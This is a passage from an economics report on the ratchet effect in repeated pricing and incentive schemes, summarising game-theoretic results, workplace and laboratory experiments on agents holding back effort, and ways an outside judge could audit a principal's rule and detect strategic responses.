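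With more rounds, even a low opening price can fail to reveal the buyer's value. Let Γ be the total weight of the later rounds, which is γ + γ² in a three-round game and γ/(1−γ) in an endless one. A high-value buyer who can pass for a low-value one in all those rounds accepts only prices up to 1 − 0.6Γ. When Γ is above 1, this limit is below 0.4, where a low-value buyer would also accept, so the seller learns nothing from a purchase. This happens when γ is above 0.618 in the three-round game and above 1/2 in the endless one. These thresholds don't depend on the values 1 and 0.4, because the buyer's largest possible gain today and its gain in each later round are both proportional to the gap between them.

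### Why different types behave alike

Martin Weitzman gave the effect its standard formula in 1980. In his model, a firm earns a bonus $b$ for each unit it produces above a target, and each new target moves a fraction λ of the way from the old target to the latest result. An extra unit today raises the next target by λ, the one after by λ(1−λ), and so on. After subtracting these later losses, the extra unit is worth

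$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\lambda}$$

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, that is 18% of the official bonus. Weitzman's planner follows a fixed rule that the firm knows, so no one breaks a promise. The firm holds back because the rule itself penalises good results.

In 1985, Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole asked what happens when the planner uses what it has learned to choose each new scheme in its own interest. Depending on the numbers, an efficient firm may reveal itself, imitate an inefficient one, or randomise. Randomising can also occur in the buyer example. Suppose the seller is initially 80% sure that the value is 1 and first charges 0.99. If high-value buyers always accepted, the seller would take a refusal as proof of a low value and cut the price to 0.4, so all but the least patient would do better to refuse. If they always refused, the seller would remain 80% sure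 and charge 1 next, so they would do better to accept. In equilibrium, a high-value buyer accepts with probability 5/6. After a refusal, the seller is only 40% sure of a high value, which makes prices of 1 and 0.4 equally profitable. It nearly always charges 1, but charges 0.4 just often enough to make a high-value buyer indifferent between accepting and refusing the first offer.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole showed in 1988 that no first-period scheme can make every type of agent reveal itself when efficiency can take any value in a range. If an agent imitates a slightly less efficient type, its first-period loss grows with the square of the gap between them, because it is moving away from its own best choice. Its second-period gain grows in proportion to the gap. When the gap is small enough, the gain exceeds the loss, so the agent is better off imitating. The same comparison made imitation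 worthwhile in the earlier game with a manipulation budget.

Laffont and Tirole also explain why a principal can't simply pay agents to reveal themselves. In the three-round game with γ = 0.9, a high-value buyer would accept such an offer only if it included the good and about 0.03 in cash. A low-value buyer would take that offer too and then refuse to buy at a price of 1 in the later rounds, a strategy they call "take the money and run".

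Oliver Hart and Tirole compared selling with renting in the same year. A seller of a durable good deals with the buyer only until it buys, so a buyer who reveals a high value by buying does not face higher prices later. The seller starts with a high price and lowers it after each refusal, and high-value buyers buy first. Renting is like the repeated games in this report, because the seller meets the buyer again after every purchase. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, summarise the result for renting, which is that in every equilibrium the seller charges the buyer's lowest possible value in all but a fixed number of final rounds. In the example above, that price would be 0.4 a round, compared with the average of 0.5 that a committed seller earns.

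### What a promise not to raise prices is worth

The loss can be much larger if some buyers value the good at almost nothing. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller who can commit charges 0.5 and earns $n/4$ on average over $n$ rounds. Without commitment, the seller's total revenue stays below a constant however long the game lasts.

Devanur and colleagues study a middle case, in which the seller promises never to raise its price after a purchase but may still lower it after a refusal. Internet and telephone contracts often fix prices in this way for a year or two.

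In a two-round game without discounting, the seller's best opening price is 0.45, and buyers worth at least 0.6 accept it. A buyer worth exactly 0.6 gains 0.15 in each round by accepting. If it refuses, the seller concludes that the value is below 0.6 and charges 0.3, so the buyer gains the same 0.3 in one round. The seller earns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.5 under full commitment. Solving longer games backwards in the same way gives the seller's average revenue, $R_n$:

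$$R_1=\tfrac14,\qquad R_n=R_{n-1}+\frac{1}{4(1+R_{n-1})}$$

| Rounds | Opening price | Revenue with the promise | Revenue with full commitment | Share of full-commitment revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 6.2 | 25 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 70 | 2,500 | 3% |

Devanur and colleagues prove that revenue grows roughly as $\sqrt{n/2}$. This is far better than constant revenue, but it is a shrinking share of what the seller would earn with full commitment. The promise protects the buyer from a higher price, but the buyer can still gain by waiting for a lower one. The more rounds remain, the longer the buyer can benefit from a price cut, so the seller has to start with a very low price to make a sale immediately. A promise not to lower prices would remove this reason to wait, but it is hard to enforce because both sides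 may gain from breaking it after the buyer refuses an offer.

If the game never ends and both sides discount equally, the seller's revenue is much harder to predict, even with the promise in place. One equilibrium gives the seller revenue of order $\sqrt{T_\gamma}$, but others give it anything from nothing to the full-commitment amount of $T_\gamma/4$. If the seller must always charge the same fraction of the highest value it still thinks possible, it can secure at least 69% of the full-commitment amount, with an opening price of about 0.586 when both sides are very patient. Devanur and colleagues also cite a 2017 result by Nicole Immorlica and others that a seller who charges several buyers the same price can earn a constant share of the full-commitment revenue without any promise, because a common price makes it harder to use what one buyer has revealed.

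Apart from commitment, these models differ from regret analysis in their assumptions about the seller and in who optimises. The seller knows the distribution of values and maximises its average revenue, while a regret bound doesn't depend on that distribution and covers the worst value. In equilibrium, each player's plan must be the best one from every point in the game onwards, and the seller correctly anticipates how every type of buyer will behave. In regret analysis, only the agent optimises, against a rule the principal can't change.

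Because of these differences, revenue figures from the two approaches are not directly comparable. With evenly spread values and γ = 0.9, the pricing rule PRRFES would earn nearly 0.5 a round over a million rounds, twice the full-commitment revenue in the table, because its seller is far more patient than the buyer. When both sides are equally patient, commitment never lowers revenue. David Baron and David Besanko proved this in 1984 by reducing the repeated game to a single sale, much as Amin and colleagues do in their lower bound.

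### Experiments on holding back

In laboratory tests, people often take time to discover the ratchet effect. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999), Chinese students and managers played the roles of firms and planners. A productive firm that produced a lot in the first period risked a harder target in the second. Players gradually moved towards hiding high productivity, but never completely. Raising the payments fivefold led more of them to hide it from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and firms had the same effect on managers, who knew the situation from their jobs, but hardly any effect on students.

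In a similar 2011 experiment by Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie-Claire Villeval, a worker chose high or low output and a firm then chose how much rent to charge the worker. Many able workers chose low output in the first period to avoid a higher rent. This behaviour almost disappeared when firms had to compete for workers, or workers for firms. Able workers have less to fear from revealing their ability if they can move to another firm.

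Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, used real work instead of abstract choices. Participants at a Texas university filled envelopes for two ten-minute periods at 20 cents per envelope. In some groups, the rate for the second period fell to 10 cents if output in the first was too high.

| Condition | Average output, first period | Share who filled 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
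| Rate never falls | 34.6 | 24% |
| Rate falls for a worker who fills more than 29 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Rate falls for all seven if at least four fill more than 29 | 33.5 | 29% |
| Same group rule, after three minutes' discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

For a typical worker who could fill 34 envelopes in the first period and 44 in the second, stopping at 29 costs $1.00 now and saves $4.40 later. Comparing the first two rows suggests that about three in five of the workers who could have passed 29 held back. Under the group rule, each worker could leave it to others to hold back, and output hardly fell until the workers could talk to each other. Cardella and Depew announced the threshold and the pay cut in advance, so the workers didn't have to guess what a manager would do. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a known rule, as in Weitzman's model, and is weaker evidence of how they respond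 to a principal that decides later.

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, by Bellemare and Shearer (2014), tested commitment directly at a tree-planting company. The company normally fixes a rate per tree before planting starts. On two blocks of land, the manager instead told workers that the 16-cent rate would go up, with back pay, if their average output in the first few days was lower than on a similar block they had already planted. The workers did not know this was an experiment.

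After allowing for the weather, Bellemare and Shearer found that output fell by 15% on the smaller block and 40% on the larger one, where workers would benefit from a higher rate for longer. The 40% figure is the fall of 571 trees a day divided by the constant in their regression, which is the predicted output at zero degrees with no rain. Measured against the actual average of 1,821 trees on the matching block, the fall is about 31%. The difference between the blocks still supports the theory, and suggests that moving workers more often reduces the incentive to hold back. But the evidence is limited, because only 15 planters worked on one block and eight on the other.

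Bojilov and colleagues have a much larger sample, about 600 salespeople at Chile's largest drinks company. About half of their pay depended on their sales relative to a monthly goal. Until August 2016, supervisors in some divisions set the goals as they liked, and some raised them much more than others after a good month. The company then moved everyone to a single formula, so some salespeople faced less ratcheting than before and others more. By comparing these changes, Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19%. Going from no ratcheting to a little did twice as much harm as going from an average amount to a lot.

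The formula was fixed, public and part of the employment contract, but it still ratcheted. Each goal was 25% of last month's sales, 15% of the month before, 10% of the month before that and 50% of the same month a year earlier. These weights sum to 100%, so selling an extra 100 cases this month raised later goals by 100 cases in total. If pay depends on the gap between sales and the goal, which is roughly true near the goal, a salesperson with a monthly γ of 0.99 keeps only about 7% of the benefit of an extra sale. A salesperson with a γ of 0.95, which might describe someone with a 5% chance of leaving each month, keeps 27%.

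Bojilov and colleagues estimate that removing ratcheting altogether would raise sales by 34% to 39%. They treat this as an upper limit, because the company would have to promise never to use past sales to set goals.

### Workers who do not notice

The largest experiments found almost no ratchet effect. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, studied 1,294 new workers in a warehouse that paid bonuses for speed relative to a target. For a randomly chosen group, working faster now meant a harder target later. Their model predicted that fully rational workers would slow down by at least 5.5%, but the actual slowdown was 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, which ran for ten months, 1,447 workers slowed down by only 1%.

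The workers did care about money, since effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm first introduced bonuses with fixed targets. But they missed the link between today's speed and tomorrow's target. In an online version of the task, only 19% mentioned this link when asked about the best strategy. When Abeler and colleagues simplified the scheme, 44% mentioned it, and workers came very close to the rational prediction.

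Bojilov and colleagues note that their salespeople had years to learn how goals worked, while the warehouse workers were new. The Chilean company also faced little competition for labour, which makes holding back more attractive, according to Charness and colleagues. A principal therefore can't assume that every agent will mislead it, or that agents' confusion will protect it for long. A firm that uses software to bid thousands of times a day is much more likely to find the link than a new warehouse worker.

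### What the search-advertising study shows

Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky in support of their model. The study shows strategic bidding, but not the kind that misleads a learning seller.

Much of Edelman and Ostrovsky's evidence comes from Overture, later part of Yahoo, where advertisers originally paid what they bid and could change their bids at any time. Bids often followed a sawtooth pattern, climbing slowly and then dropping suddenly. To see why, suppose that the top position on the page brings 200 clicks a day and the second brings 100. Two advertisers value a click at $1.00 and $0.60, and the lowest allowed bid is $0.10. They keep outbidding each other by a cent for the top position. At about $0.35, the weaker advertiser would earn as much from the second position at the minimum bid, so it drops its bid to $0.10. Its rival then cuts its bid to $0.11,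 and the climb starts again.

At each step, the advertiser makes the bid that earns it the most, given its rival's current bid. It gives up nothing today to change what the seller believes, and the same pattern would appear if the seller learned nothing. A useful test is whether the agent would act differently if its response had no effect on the principal's later choices. A buyer who refuses a good price to lower the next one would then accept, but the advertisers would bid as before because they are reacting to each other. The study is good evidence that advertisers adapt quickly to the rules of an auction and that this can cost the seller money. The tree-planting and sales studies are closer to the behaviour in the theory, although they concern workers instead of buyers.

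### Checking the principal's rule

An outside judge, such as an auditor or a regulator, can often check the principal more easily than the agent. If the principal has published its rule and kept a record of every action and response, the judge can rerun the rule on the record and see whether it produces the same actions. If the rule uses random numbers, the principal would have to deposit them with a third party before the first round.

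The judge can test a delay in a similar way. If the principal says it waits 70 rounds before using a response, the judge can change the latest 69 responses in a copy of the record and run the rule again. The next action should stay the same. If it does, this shows that the published program follows the delay, but the judge also needs to confirm that recent responses don't affect the principal's decisions in some other way, such as through a manager who overrides the program.

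A principal can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Cardella and Depew describe how managers have got around promises not to cut piece rates by bringing in new workers at a lower rate, moving existing workers to other jobs, or reclassifying the job. A seller could do the same by renaming a product or treating a returning customer as a new one. The judge should therefore ask what the promise covers and who can declare that it no longer applies.

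Even a rule that passes all these tests may encourage agents to hold back, as the Chilean formula did. The judge can measure this by adding one honest high response to the record and calculating how much worse the agent's later terms become.

### Signs of manipulation in the responses

Signs that agents are holding back can be clear when a rule has a sharp threshold. In Cardella and Depew's study, 36% of workers stopped at 28 or 29 envelopes when filling more than 29 led to a pay cut, compared with 2% when it didn't. The judge needs a comparison group like this because some agents would stop near the threshold anyway.

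A slowdown near a target is harder to interpret. At the Chilean company, daily sales were 12% lower once a salesperson had reached 90% of the monthly goal, and 27% lower beyond 120%. Bojilov and colleagues interpret this as salespeople holding back to avoid higher goals. But commission also stopped rising at 125% of the goal, so salespeople close to that point had less to gain from another sale even if higher sales did not raise later goals.

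Early refusals are weak evidence on their own, because a buyer who holds out for lower prices can leave the same record as an honest buyer with a lower value. A refusal is more suspicious if the same buyer accepts a higher price when its answer can't affect later prices.

A judge could therefore look for a jump in the responses when agents no longer gain by holding back. In the last round, a buyer who has held out for low prices should accept any price below its value. Tree planters on the smaller block planted 22% more trees a day once the trial was over, and those on the larger block planted 32% more. But the company had also raised their rate from 16 to 20 cents by then, which could explain part of the increase. An advertiser might likewise buy more in its last week because its budget is about to expire.

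To separate these explanations, the principal can choose some rounds at random throughout the game, announce as each begins that it will never use the answer, and charge the same prices as in ordinary rounds. Suppose a buyer whose value varies accepts a price of 0.5 in 90 of 100 such rounds but only 70 of 100 ordinary ones. The gap is more than three and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Budgets and changes in value would affect both kinds of round equally.

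This test works only if the agent believes the announcement. Workers on the larger tree-planting block still planted fewer trees after the trial than on the matching block, despite the higher rate. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the workers may have feared revealing that they had held back earlier. An agent with the same fear would keep up its pretence in the exempt rounds, and the judge would see no gap.
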